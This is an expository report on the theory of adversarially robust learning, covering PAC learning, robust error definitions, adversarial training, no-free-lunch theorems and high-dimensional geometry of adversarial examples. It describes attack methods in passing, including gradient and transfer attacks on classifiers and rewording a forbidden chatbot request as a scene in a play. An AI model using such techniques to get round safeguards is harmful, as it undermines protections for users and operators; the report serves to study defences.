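# Theoretical limits of learning against adversarial inputs: do they favour attackers or defenders?

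## What does it mean to learn from examples, and to learn robustly?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how learned models, such as spam filters, image classifiers, game-playing programs and chatbots, behave when an attacker chooses inputs to make them give a wrong or forbidden output. Such inputs are called adversarial. The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces the subject to a theoretical paper of 1988 and to work in 2004 on fooling spam filters. It grew quickly after 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues, and independently Biggio and colleagues, showed how to compute small changes to an input that alter a classifier's answer. Since then, according to NIST, researchers have repeatedly published defences tested only against weak attacks, and stronger attacks have then broken them.

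That record might reflect a fundamental limit or immature engineering. Learning theory offers a way to tell which. It is the mathematical study of what a program can infer from finitely many examples, and its basic terms are defined for settings without an attacker.

### Learning from examples

Suppose a program must sort sensor readings between 0 and 1 into two groups. The correct rule, which the program does not know, gives label 1 to every reading of 0.50 or more and label 0 to the rest.

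The data distribution is the probability distribution that generates the readings. Here it is uniform, so stretches of the line of equal length are equally likely to contain a reading. The training sample is a finite list of readings with their correct labels, such as (0.12, 0), (0.47, 0) and (0.81, 1), each drawn independently from the distribution. The hypothesis class is a set of candidate rules, and we judge the learner against the best of them. Here it contains all threshold rules, which output 1 at or above some cut-off and 0 below it.

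Suppose the learner chooses a cut-off of 0.51. Its ordinary error is the probability that it mislabels a new random reading. The learned rule and the correct rule disagree only on readings between 0.50 and 0.51, so the ordinary error is 0.01.

The standard way to pick a rule is empirical risk minimisation, which takes a rule in the class that makes the fewest mistakes on the training sample. For thresholds this means any cut-off between the highest reading with label 0 and the lowest reading with label 1. Such a cut-off can be more than 0.01 away from 0.50 only if the sample has no readings in one of the two strips of width 0.01 on either side of 0.50. A sample of *m* readings has none in a given strip with probability 0.99^*m*, so the chance that at least one of the two strips is empty is at most 2 × 0.99^*m*. This bound falls below 5% at about 370 readings.

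This is an example of PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. "Probably" refers to the 95% confidence and "approximately" to the tolerated error of 0.01. A class of rules is PAC learnable if some algorithm can come as close as we like to the best rule in the class, with whatever confidence we choose, from a finite sample whose size doesn't depend on the data's distribution. Theorists call this guarantee distribution-free. We assumed a uniform distribution above only to keep the arithmetic simple, and about 370 readings would be enough for any other distribution too.

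The choice of class matters a great deal. If the class contained every conceivable rule, empirical risk minimisation could return a rule that memorises the training labels and answers 0 everywhere else. That rule makes no mistakes on the sample and is wrong on half of all fresh readings. (The no-free-lunch theorems, which rule out a learner that succeeds on every task, generalise this problem.)

VC dimension measures how rich a class is by the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds have VC dimension 1 because they can give a single point either label, but no threshold gives 1 to the smaller of two points and 0 to the larger. Intervals on a line have VC dimension 2, because no interval can contain the outer two of three points and leave out the middle one. Rectangles with sides parallel to the axes have VC dimension 4. The number of adjustable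 parameters is an unreliable guide to richness, since one family of sine curves with a single parameter has infinite VC dimension. A class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and empirical risk minimisation is then enough to learn it. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) starts from this result, the central theorem of the field.

### Adding an attacker

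All of this concerns random inputs. With 370 readings we can be fairly sure that the learner's mistakes are rare, but that offers little protection against someone who searches for them.

Theorists model the attacker by specifying a perturbation set *U*(*x*) for each input *x*, which contains the altered versions of *x* that the attacker may submit. For images, *U*(*x*) is usually every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small fixed amount. In the sensor example, the attacker may shift a reading by up to 0.05 in either direction. Some perturbation sets are much harder to write down. If a chatbot must refuse to help with a certain crime, *x* is a request for that help, the correct label is "refuse", and *U*(*x*) contains every rewording that still asks for the same thing, a set that nobody can list in full.

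Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, define the robust error of a rule *h* as

R(*h*) = Pr over (*x*, *y*) [ there is some *z* in *U*(*x*) with *h*(*z*) ≠ *y* ],

where *x* is a random input and *y* its label. Ordinary error is the probability of being wrong on a random input. Robust error is the probability of being wrong on some allowed alteration of a random input. If *U*(*x*) contains nothing but *x* itself, the two coincide. Notice how strict the definition is. One bad point in *U*(*x*) counts as a full failure, however many good points surround it, and the cost of finding that point does not enter the formula.

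With the learned cut-off of 0.51, readings from 0.46 to 0.50 have label 0, but the attacker can raise them to 0.51 or more, where the rule outputs 1. Readings from 0.50 to 0.56 have label 1, but the attacker can make the rule output 0 by lowering them below 0.51 (the rule already misclassifies those that start below 0.51). The two bands have probability 0.04 and 0.06, so the robust error is 0.10, ten times the ordinary error.

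The correct cut-off of 0.50 also has robust error 0.10, since the attacker can move every reading between 0.45 and 0.55 across it. The learner's small mistake is therefore not the cause. Any rule that always answers has robust error of at least 0.10, because the data lie right up to the boundary. Each reading *x* between 0.40 and 0.50 can be paired with the reading *x* + 0.10. The attacker can move both to the midpoint, *x* + 0.05, where any single answer is wrong for one of them.

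### Whose label counts

It is odd for a correct rule to fail on a tenth of its inputs. Suppose the attacker shifts a reading from 0.48 to 0.52 and the model answers 1. The original reading had label 0, but 1 is the correct label for 0.52. The model is wrong about the part if the attacker only disguised a faulty one, but right if the part itself has changed.

In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018), Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody separated definitions that earlier papers had mixed together. The formula above compares the model's answer with the true label of the original input. An alternative compares it with the true label of the altered input. The attacker then has to reach an input on which the learned rule and the correct rule disagree, which here means the strip from 0.50 to 0.51. Readings between 0.45 and 0.56 are close enough to reach it, so the learned rule scores 0.11 and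 the correct rule scores zero.

| Cut-off | Ordinary error | Robust error, original label | Robust error, altered input's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 (learned) | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.50 (correct) | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

(A further definition ignores the truth and asks only whether the model's answer changes. Both cut-offs score 0.10 on it.)

The gap can be much wider. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of parity rules, which report whether the number of ones at certain positions in a string of bits is odd or even. Flipping one relevant bit always changes the true answer, so the correct parity rule, judged by the original label, has robust error 1 against an attacker who may flip a single bit. The original-label definition also gives strange results when the attacker is very strong. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against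 Evasion Attacks* (2023) points out that if every alteration is allowed, a constant rule minimises the original-label error, whereas the true rule minimises the error judged by the altered input's true label. In the sensor example, a weaker attacker is enough. Once shifts of 0.25 are allowed, the correct cut-off fails on half of all readings and does no better than a rule that always answers 1.

For these reasons Gourdeau and colleagues prefer the altered input's label. Practitioners mostly use the original input's label, because they have it. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that error against the altered input's label is usually impossible to measure, since nobody has labelled the altered points. The two definitions agree when no allowed alteration changes the true label. A photograph of a cat with slightly different pixel values is still a photograph of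 a cat. If sensor readings never fell between 0.44 and 0.56, the cut-off of 0.51 would have zero robust error under either definition. Without further qualification, robust error means the original-label version, but some impossibility theorems depend on the altered-label version and do not automatically apply to the original-label one.

### Training against attacks

Robust empirical risk minimisation, the obvious adaptation of the standard method, chooses the rule in the class with the fewest robust errors on the training data. For cut-offs near 0.50, the robust errors are the training readings within 0.05 of the cut-off, so the method looks for the window of width 0.10 that contains the fewest readings and places the cut-off at its centre. If that window happens to be centred on 0.53, the method returns 0.53. The ordinary error rises to 0.03, while the true robust error stays at 0.10. With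 a finite sample, minimising robust errors can therefore reduce accuracy without improving robustness.

A neural network that classifies images has far too many possible alterations to check one by one. Adversarial training replaces the full check with a search. In the version of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the network's parameters θ should solve

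min over θ of the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over allowed δ of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ],

where δ is the alteration and the loss *L* is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The inner maximisation is an attack. It starts from a random allowed alteration of a training image, works out which small change to each pixel would raise the loss, takes a step that way, and moves the result back into the perturbation set if it has strayed outside. After several such steps, the outer minimisation adjusts the parameters so that the network gives the altered image its original label. Then the process repeats with the updated network. The strength of the attack matters. When Mądry and colleagues trained against an attack that took just one large step, the networks learned to cope with that attack and had no robustness against the repeated version.

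They also illustrate why ordinary training is not enough. A straight line can separate two groups of points but still cut through some of the small squares drawn around the points to represent their perturbation sets. A boundary that avoids all the squares has to bend, and the ordinary training objective does not reward that bending.

On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, an ordinarily trained network reached 95.2% accuracy on unaltered images. The adversarially trained network reached 87.3% on the same images and 45.8% against the strongest attack tested. Adversarial training made the network more robust, but only partly, and it reduced accuracy on unaltered images. These are early figures, but the pattern is still recognisable in NIST's assessment, which lists adversarial training among the most promising mitigations and reduced accuracy among its drawbacks.

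Montasser, like Hanneke and Shaeiri, treats robust empirical risk minimisation as the formal counterpart of adversarial training. The match is imperfect because adversarial training searches for the worst alteration of each training image and can miss it. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses were close together. They took this as evidence that similar methods would not find anything much worse, but conceded that isolated worse points might exist. Hanneke and Shaeiri also point to robust overfitting, in which further adversarial training keeps lowering the robust loss on the training images while robustness on new images gets worse.

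### What the attacker knows

The formula for robust error takes the worst alteration in *U*(*x*), so it assumes that the attacker always finds it. Real attackers differ in their knowledge of the system and their access to it. NIST describes a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works and may only be able to send queries and read the answers, like a customer of an online service. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, for example of the architecture but not the parameters.

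In the sensor example, the distinction hardly matters. A white-box attacker can see that the cut-off is 0.51. A black-box attacker submits 0.50 and gets 0, submits 0.75 and gets 1, then keeps halving the remaining interval. After seven queries, that interval is less than 0.01 wide. The same search is much harder for an image, which has thousands of dimensions instead of one.

A black-box attacker can also train a substitute model, use full knowledge of it to craft adversarial images, and submit those images to the real target. Mądry and colleagues measured how much less effective this is than a white-box attack. Their CIFAR-10 network had 50.0% accuracy against a seven-step white-box attack. Its accuracy was 64.2% when the attack images came from a separately trained copy of the network, and 86.0%, close to its accuracy with no attack, when they came from a copy trained only on unaltered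 images. Secrecy therefore helped this defender, by an amount that depended on how good a copy the attacker could make.

### Three tests

A claim that a model "can be attacked" may mean several things, and three tests keep them apart.

1. Do failing inputs exist?
2. Can an attacker find them at an affordable cost?
3. Can the defender prevent, detect or refuse them?

A robust error above zero shows only that adversarial inputs exist, not that an attacker can find them. A correct password always exists too, but a guesser who would need 2^100 attempts to find it is no threat. Cryptographers therefore define security against only those attackers who have limited computing time. Mądry and colleagues had this convention in mind when they considered only attackers who search by following gradients.

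The sensor does badly on the first two tests. A tenth of its readings can be altered to produce a wrong answer, and an attacker needs at most a handful of queries to find such an alteration. On the third test, the pairing argument shows that prevention is impossible for any rule that always answers. Detection is also impossible, because a reading that the attacker has moved to 0.52 is identical to an honest 0.52. The remaining defence is refusal: if the learner knows that its cut-off is accurate to within 0.01, it can decline to answer between 0.45 and 0.57. The attacker can then no longer cause a wrong answer, but the defender turns away 12% of honest readings.

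## Do the no-free-lunch theorems imply that every learner can be attacked?

The no-free-lunch theorems do not show that every useful learner can be attacked, because they assume that every labelling of the inputs is possible, and useful learners do not make that assumption. Under that assumption, the theorems formalise a general argument for vulnerability. A finite sample cannot determine the right answer for every possible input, so any learner must guess on some inputs, and an attacker can search for the wrong guesses. The sensor was vulnerable because its readings came right up to the boundary between the two labels, but this argument would apply whatever the data look like.

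### All learners are equal on average

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, studied a learner's error on inputs outside its training sample. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate his result with an example about oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds, and each kind is either tasty or not. The learner has tried six of the eight kinds, so there are four ways to label the other two. Whatever the learner predicts, one labelling makes both predictions right, one makes both wrong, and two make one right and one wrong, so its error on the untried kinds, averaged over the four labellings, is 1/2. A learner with different predictions has the same four error rates in a different order, so its average is also 1/2.

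Wolpert proved that every learner has an average error of 1/2 on unseen inputs if there are two labels, every mistake counts the same and the average gives equal weight to every possible labelling. With other ways of scoring, such as squared error, Wolpert found that some learners do have an advantage. One consequence of the 1/2 result is that cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning methods, does no better than "anti-cross-validation" when averaged over all labellings. Cross-validation holds back part of the sample and picks the method that predicts that part best, while anti-cross-validation picks the method that predicts it worst.

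This is compatible with the guarantee for the sensor, where about 370 readings were enough to learn a threshold from any distribution, because the two results concern different questions. PAC theory bounds the chance of a misleading fit. If coin flips had decided the labels of the 370 readings, the chance that some threshold fitted them all would be 371/2^370, which is less than one in 10^108. Wolpert takes the fit as given and asks what to expect next, and in a world of coin flips the next label is still a coin flip. He therefore argued that low error on the training sample, a small VC dimension and a large sample do not together ensure low error on unseen inputs. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) defends the second question as the relevant one, since the learner knows the sample but not the labelling. But the answer to that question depends on how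 probable coin-flip worlds were to begin with.

### A bad task for every learner

A version in the textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, needs no assumption about which labellings are probable. Hirata (2026), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, gives a proof of it that the proof-checking program Isabelle has verified. Take any learner for a two-label problem, and any sample size smaller than half the number of possible inputs. Then there is a data distribution for which

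- some rule has zero error, and
- with probability at least 1/7 over the sample, the learner returns a rule with error of at least 1/8.

So the task is perfectly learnable, but this learner has a fair chance of doing badly on it.

To see how the proof works, suppose there are five possible inputs and the sample contains two examples. We ignore one input and make the other four, A, B, C and D, equally likely. There are 16 ways to label these four.

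Say the sample happens to contain A and B. Sort the 16 labellings into eight pairs, so that the two labellings in a pair differ only on C. The learner receives exactly the same labelled sample from both members of a pair, so it gives the same answer on C for both, and that answer is wrong for exactly one of them. Averaged over the 16 labellings, its error on C is therefore 1/2. The same goes for D. Since C and D together have probability 1/2, the learner's average error is at least 1/4. (If both draws happen to land on the same input, three inputs remain unseen and the average is at least 3/8.)

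This is true of every possible sample, so the learner's expected error, averaged over the 16 labellings, is at least 1/4. An average cannot exceed its largest member, so at least one labelling gives the learner an expected error of 1/4 or more, and that labelling is the bad task. On this task, the error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. If that probability, *p*, were below 1/7, the expected error would be less than *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 1/8, which is less than 1/4.

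The result gets worse for the learner as the number of inputs grows. MLweb's *No free lunch theorems* shows that, with *K* equally likely inputs and *N* examples, the expected error for the worst labelling is at least ½(1 − 1/*K*)^*N*. This bound is 0.28 for four inputs and two examples. For a million inputs and a thousand examples it is 0.4995, practically the same as guessing. This is also why the class of all rules on an infinite set of inputs is not PAC learnable.

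Neither theorem involves an attacker of the kind this report considers. In the textbook proof, an opponent who knows the learner chooses the true labelling, and the test input is drawn at random. Someone attacking a deployed classifier chooses the input but cannot change the true labelling. The opponent also targets one particular learner, and a different learner that always returns the chosen labelling would make no errors on the same task.

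### From the theorems to attackers

Getting from these theorems to a claim about attackers takes an argument with three premises.

1. A finite sample leaves the correct labels of some inputs undetermined.
2. On those inputs the learner can only guess, so some of its answers are wrong.
3. An attacker needs only one wrong answer.

The conclusion is that an attacker can defeat every learner.

The argument works in the setting of Wolpert's theorem, where every labelling is equally likely, if the attacker can submit any input. With 20 unseen inputs, the chance that the learner gets all of them right is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. About half of the unseen inputs produce a wrong answer, so an attacker who tries them at random needs about two attempts to find one. The defender can be safe only by refusing every input outside the training sample, which amounts to giving up on learning.

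Restricting the hypothesis class can let the learner infer labels it has not seen. Suppose four inputs are numbered 1 to 4 and the correct rule is a threshold, which gives label 0 to every input below some point and label 1 to the rest. Only five of the 16 labellings fit such a rule. If the sample shows that input 2 has label 0 and input 3 has label 1, then input 1 must have label 0 and input 4 must have label 1. The learner has seen only half of the inputs but knows all the labels, so an attacker has no wrong answer to find. The textbook proof fails here at the pairing step, because changing the label of input 1 alone would give the sequence 1, 0, 1, 1, which no threshold produces.

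If the sample had contained only inputs 1 and 4, with labels 0 and 1, the labels of 2 and 3 would still be open. How many labels finite data leave open therefore depends on the class as well as the sample. With 370 sensor readings, the gap between the highest reading labelled 0 and the lowest labelled 1 is about 0.005 wide on average, and all labels outside that gap are determined.

A learner that has to guess could still be right everywhere, so it is a separate mistake to claim that it must be wrong somewhere. For any set of guesses, some labelling makes them bad, but the world has only one labelling, and a learner whose assumptions suit it may guess well everywhere. A learner can also decline to guess. A threshold learner that does so inside the gap never gives a wrong answer, and there are abstaining learners with guarantees for arbitrary test inputs in richer classes too.

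One wrong answer is enough for an attacker only if the attacker can find the input that produces it and is allowed to submit that input. The sensor's attacker could reach the strip of wrong answers from only 11% of readings. The limit on alterations can also help the defender infer labels. If no allowed alteration changes the true label, and a training reading of 0.12 has label 0, then all readings from 0.07 to 0.17 also have label 0. Adversarial training relies on this when it gives an altered photograph the label of the original.

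Restricting the class does not by itself make a learner safe. Thresholds are about as simple as a class can be, and the sensor still had a robust error of 0.10. But the no-free-lunch theorems do not show that every learner can be attacked. If attackers have an advantage against learners that begin with sensible restrictions, it must have another explanation, such as the geometry of the inputs or the amount of data or computation that robust learning needs. It also matters a great deal whether the restriction is true of the world, which the published replies to the theorems address.

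### Does the world allow every labelling?

The assumption most open to criticism is the equal weighting of all labellings. Sterkenburg and Grünwald, building on work from the 1990s, point out that under this weighting a new input is always equally likely to have either label, however many examples the learner has seen. The weighting therefore assumes that learning is impossible, which is why all learners perform equally well under it.

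Wolpert replies that the weighting is a tool for comparing algorithms, and writes in the 2020 paper that it should not be read as a description of the world. Wolpert's point is that knowing the real distribution of problems is non-uniform is not enough to show which algorithm suits it. The 1996 paper also put the burden of proof on the user of an algorithm. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this is backwards, and that anyone who claims all learners are equivalent must justify the weighting behind the claim. They seem right. But the argument about attackers needs only a weaker claim than equivalence, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept, that no procedure working from data alone succeeds on every problem where some other procedure would.

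Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, treat the question as partly empirical. They use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given piece of data. At most a fraction 2^(1−*k*) of all *n*-bit strings have a program at least *k* bits shorter than the string, so a saving of even 100 bits is overwhelming evidence against pure chance. Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels of CIFAR-10 and several tabular datasets, counting the size of the network as part of the compressed file. The savings were large enough to reject the hypothesis of random labels with extremely high confidence. They also proved a no-free-lunch theorem showing that no model of bounded size does appreciably better than chance on a large enough set of randomly labelled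 data, but this theorem does not apply to real data, because real data are compressible.

The same paper has evidence that neural networks favour simple patterns even outside the domains they were designed for. Small networks built for images still generalised well on tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, that had been rearranged as pictures. The language model GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probability to number sequences that needed longer formulas. Untrained networks similarly favoured repetitive sequences.

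This explains well why learning works, but it is less helpful to a defender because it concerns data as they ordinarily occur. Suppose every cow in a set of training photographs is standing on grass. "Animals of this shape are cows" and "animals on green backgrounds are cows" are both simple rules that fit the data. A learner that prefers simple rules may choose the second, and an attacker can then fool it with a photograph of a cow on a beach. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish learning problems on which a learner generalises badly from adversarial test inputs on which a model fails. Their evidence undermines the no-free-lunch argument's assumption about the world, but it does not show that trained models resist attack.

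Sterkenburg and Grünwald offer a different response, which doesn't require the world as a whole to be simple. They distinguish a "data-only" learner, which turns a sample directly into a rule, from a "model-dependent" one, which takes both a sample and a set of assumptions. Empirical risk minimisation is model-dependent, because it produces no rule until someone supplies a hypothesis class, such as the thresholds or the rectangles, and it then picks a rule from that class. The no-free-lunch theorems rule out a universal data-only learner, but empirical risk minimisation is still guaranteed to come close to the best rule in whatever suitable class the user chose. In this sense, minimising errors on the sample is better justified than maximising them, even though the two are equal in Wolpert's average. However, *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) explains that this justification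 is always relative to the chosen model, and that no model has an absolute justification.

This reply is probably the most useful one for the contest between attackers and defenders, because it indicates where a defence might fail. A defender's guarantee depends on its assumptions, which include the choice of class and, in ordinary PAC learning, the assumption that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training sample. Anyone who deliberately chooses test inputs violates the distribution assumption, and this is clear without the no-free-lunch theorems.

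The last reply comes from an online debate about whether the no-free-lunch theorems rule out general intelligence, as some people have argued. AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI safety, answers in a piece on the forum LessWrong that a system only has to perform well in our universe, which is highly structured. The sequences that a good predictor gets wrong may be completely random or "designed to trick it", and the piece treats those errors as unimportant. This is a convincing answer to the claim about general intelligence, but it concedes the security worry that a system can fail on inputs designed to trick it. The people who design such inputs live in the same universe as the system, and these failures matter a great deal to its owner. However, attackers still have to find the inputs, and there is a no-free-lunch theorem for search too.

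### The same limit applies to attackers

An attacker searches the allowed inputs for one with a high score, such as the model's loss on that input. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that all search methods that never repeat a query do equally well when averaged over all possible ways of assigning scores to inputs. Any advantage a method has on one class of problems is therefore offset by its performance on the rest. On this average, a method that always moves towards higher scores finds high scores no faster than one that always moves towards lower scores or one that picks inputs at random.

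An attacker who knows nothing about the target is in this position. If one allowed input in a million makes the model fail, the attacker should expect to need about a million queries, and no choice of method will reduce that number. AISafety.info reports a related remark by the researcher David Dalrymple that under worst-case assumptions the problem is too easy to be interesting, because trying everything is already optimal.

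So the no-free-lunch theorems are symmetrical. A learner without assumptions cannot predict, and an attacker without knowledge cannot search efficiently. In the 2020 paper Wolpert writes the performance of a search method as an inner product, which for expected performance comes to

expected performance = sum over all targets *f* of P(*f*) × [ performance of the method on *f* ],

where P(*f*) is the probability of meeting target *f*. The sum is large when the method does well on the targets that actually turn up. Wolpert calls this being "aligned" with the distribution of problems, and a similar formula covers learning. Attackers of machine learning systems have several ways to achieve it.

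Gradients are the most direct way for an attacker to exploit a network's structure. Wolpert and Macready's average is dominated by targets in which the score of one input doesn't help predict the scores of its neighbours. A trained neural network, by contrast, is a formula whose loss changes gradually for most small changes to the input. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and an attacker who has the network's parameters can run the network once forwards and once backwards to learn which small change to each number would raise the loss. Testing the numbers one at a time would take thousands of queries, and on a random target the results would not help the attacker choose the next step.

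An attacker who doesn't have a model's parameters can get gradients from a separately trained copy. This works to the extent that separately trained models make similar mistakes, and they often do. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, gradients from such a copy were less useful to the attacker than gradients from the target model, but far more useful than no gradients.

Human intuition serves the same purpose, though it is harder to put into a formula. Someone who rewrites a forbidden request as a scene in a play is guessing that the training examples contained few such scenes, and people have a fair idea of what training examples contain. Wolpert observes that researchers have spent thousands of person-years on the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a list of cities, and that their methods have presumably become aligned with the kinds of instance they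 care about. Attackers improve their methods in the same way when they exchange techniques that worked on earlier models.

The no-free-lunch theorems do not account for an asymmetry between attacker and defender. The attacker needs to learn about the trained model, which already exists and which the attacker can query or, in the white-box case, inspect directly. The defender needs to learn the correct answer to every input that anyone might submit, and has only examples to learn from. It is easier to learn about the model than about the correct answers. However, the model's owner has at least as much access to it as any attacker and can run the same searches before release, as adversarial training does at every training step.

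The result that all methods perform equally well on average may also not hold when attacker and defender adapt to each other. Wolpert mentions that free lunches exist in co-evolution, where a method has to produce a strong player and the only evidence of strength is how players fare against one another. Some methods for doing this beat others even on average over all possible games. Training a model against an attack that changes along with it looks more like co-evolution than like a search for a fixed target.

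### A theorem about attacks with the same name

One result called a no-free-lunch theorem does include an attacker. In *SoK*, a survey of the security and privacy of machine learning, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) proved that the learner's loss goes up by a definite amount when an attacker may be present.

In their model an attacker turns up with probability *q* and replaces the ordinary distribution of test inputs with another one. Let *L* be the loss of the best rule in the hypothesis class on ordinary inputs. The attack is "α-effective" if the best rule in the class for the attacker's distribution has loss *L* + α. This is a demanding definition. It is not enough that the deployed rule does badly under attack. Every rule in the class must do badly, including the one best suited to the attack. The theorem is that any learner that picks its rule from the class, even at random,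 then has an overall loss of at least

*L* + *q*α.

This is because with probability 1 − *q* the inputs are ordinary and the loss is at least *L*, and with probability *q* they come from the attacker and the loss is at least *L* + α.

A variation on the sensor example shows how such an attack can arise. Suppose that readings below 0.02 come from a fault and should also have label 1. No threshold can give label 1 to both ends of the scale and label 0 to the middle, so the best cut-off is still 0.50, with a loss of 0.02. An attacker now submits readings spread evenly between 0 and 0.04. The lower half of these readings should have label 1 and the upper half label 0, so every threshold gets at least half of them wrong. The attack is 0.48-effective. If the attacker is present a tenth of the time, the learner's loss is at least 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.48 = 0.068. More data would not help, since the learner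 already has the best threshold, but a class of rules with two cut-offs would, because it contains the correct rule.

Papernot and colleagues prove a general version of this remedy. If the best rule in a richer class has a loss at least β lower on every distribution, the learner can bring its loss below *L* + *q*α − β. This improvement holds only against attacks designed for the simpler class, and an attacker who finds an effective attack on the richer class removes it.

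The theorem has little in common with the earlier ones besides its name. Wolpert and the textbook let the true labelling vary and find that a learner with too few assumptions cannot succeed. Papernot and colleagues fix the distribution and the class, assume enough data to find the best rule in the class, and find that a learner with too narrow a class does worse when the attacker concentrates on inputs that the class handles badly. Their remedy is a larger class, whereas the remedy for the textbook theorem is a smaller one. The results are compatible, and together they require a class rich enough to contain a good rule for the attacker's inputs and small enough for the learner to identify that rule from the data. Papernot and colleagues acknowledge that a richer class trained on a fixed amount of data may overfit.

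Their theorem also assumes that an effective attack exists. They use an illustration to argue that such attacks are probably common, but they leave open when one exists and how much effort it would take. They also say that nobody can manipulate a classifier that gives the right answer on every possible input. This is true if we judge the answer by the altered input's label, but it can be false if we judge by the original's, as in the sensor example. A later "no free lunch" theorem, by Elvis Dohmatob, derives the existence of adversarial inputs from the geometry of high-dimensional distributions, not from the limits of finite data.

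## Does high-dimensional geometry make adversarial examples unavoidable?

Dohmatob's *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness* (2019) is one of several papers from 2018 and 2019 on the geometry of adversarial examples, which are adversarial inputs made by a small alteration. Their results hold however much data the learner has. For some distributions, if a classifier is wrong on a small fraction of random inputs, nearly every input is close to one that it gets wrong, so an attacker can cause an error by slightly altering almost any input. Photographs probably do not follow such a distribution, though, and measurements suggest that geometry explains only some of image classifiers' failures.

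### A small error set lies close to almost everything

A classifier's error set is the set of inputs it gets wrong. Suppose this set has a probability of 1%. An attacker who can move an input by a distance *e* succeeds on every input within *e* of the error set. What fraction of inputs is that?

Take inputs that consist of 10,000 numbers, each drawn independently from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The squares of these numbers average 1, so a typical input has a squared length of about 10,000 and a length of about 100. Suppose the classifier is wrong whenever the first number exceeds 2.33, which happens 1% of the time. The inputs within *e* of the error set are those whose first number exceeds 2.33 − *e*, and their probability is

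Φ(−2.33 + *e*),

where Φ(*t*) is the probability that a standard normal number is below *t*. At *e* = 2.33 this is Φ(0), or one half. The attacker can therefore cause an error on half of all inputs with a change of about 2% of their length.

This error set has the best possible shape for the defender. Under the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, used in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018), the points within distance *e* of an error set with probability Φ(*a*) have a total probability of at least Φ(*a* + *e*), whatever the set's shape. Scattering the same errors over many small pockets only puts more inputs close to an error.

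| Ordinary error | Distance that reaches half of inputs | Distance that reaches 99% of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 4.65 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 | 6.05 |
| 1 in 10 million | 5.20 | 7.53 |

Cutting the classifier's error rate by a factor of 100,000 only slightly more than doubles the distance the attacker needs. The formula does not include the number of dimensions, but the length of a typical input grows with the number of dimensions, so the same change becomes smaller relative to the input.

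Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, observed the effect in trained networks. The network had to tell which of two spheres a point came from, where the spheres lay in 500 dimensions and had the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, it made no mistakes on 20 million fresh ones. The researchers then searched for errors by following gradients, keeping each point on its own sphere so that its true label could not change. They found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. They also proved that the average distance to an error can be at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − error)/√*n* in *n* dimensions, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For an error rate of one in ten million, this limit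 is 0.23, not much more than the network's 0.18.

The theorem applies only to classifiers that make some errors, and a perfect classifier exists for this task. A simpler network, whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, learned a perfect boundary from unlimited training data. When Gilmer and colleagues trained it on a million points, it still made no mistakes on 20 million test points, but most of the ellipsoid's 500 axes had the wrong length and adversarial examples reappeared. So on this dataset, making a classifier much more robust requires removing errors that are already too rare for ordinary testing to detect.

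### What the theorems assume about the data

The sphere result depends on the data being spread evenly, which leaves no region where errors could sit far from everything else. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extends the result to any distribution that has concentration of measure, meaning that almost all points lie close to any set of non-negligible probability. The proof expands the error set once to cover half of the inputs, and again to cover nearly all of them. In one of the new cases, the input has *n* independent parts and the attacker may replace some of them. On the order of √*n* replacements are then enough, which for 10,000 parts means hundreds. The independence assumption holds for a list of coin flips, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly related, and the paper leaves open whether images are concentrated.

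Dohmatob's condition concerns the cost of moving probability around. Picture the distribution of one class as a pile of sand. The condition, an inequality named after the mathematician Michel Talagrand, limits how far the sand has to travel to form any other distribution. The root-mean-square distance is at most σ√(2*K*), where σ measures the spread of the class and *K* is the relative entropy, a standard measure of how much the new distribution differs from the old. Now let the new distribution be the same class restricted to the inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Its relative entropy is ln(1/err), where err is the error rate on that class. All the sand can therefore move into the error set over an average distance of at most

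σ√(2 ln(1/err)),

so a random member of the class is, on average, no further than this from an error. With 1% error the bound is 3.03σ, a little looser than the 2.33 we found for the Gaussian. Past this distance, Dohmatob shows, accuracy under attack falls at least as fast as the tail of a bell curve.

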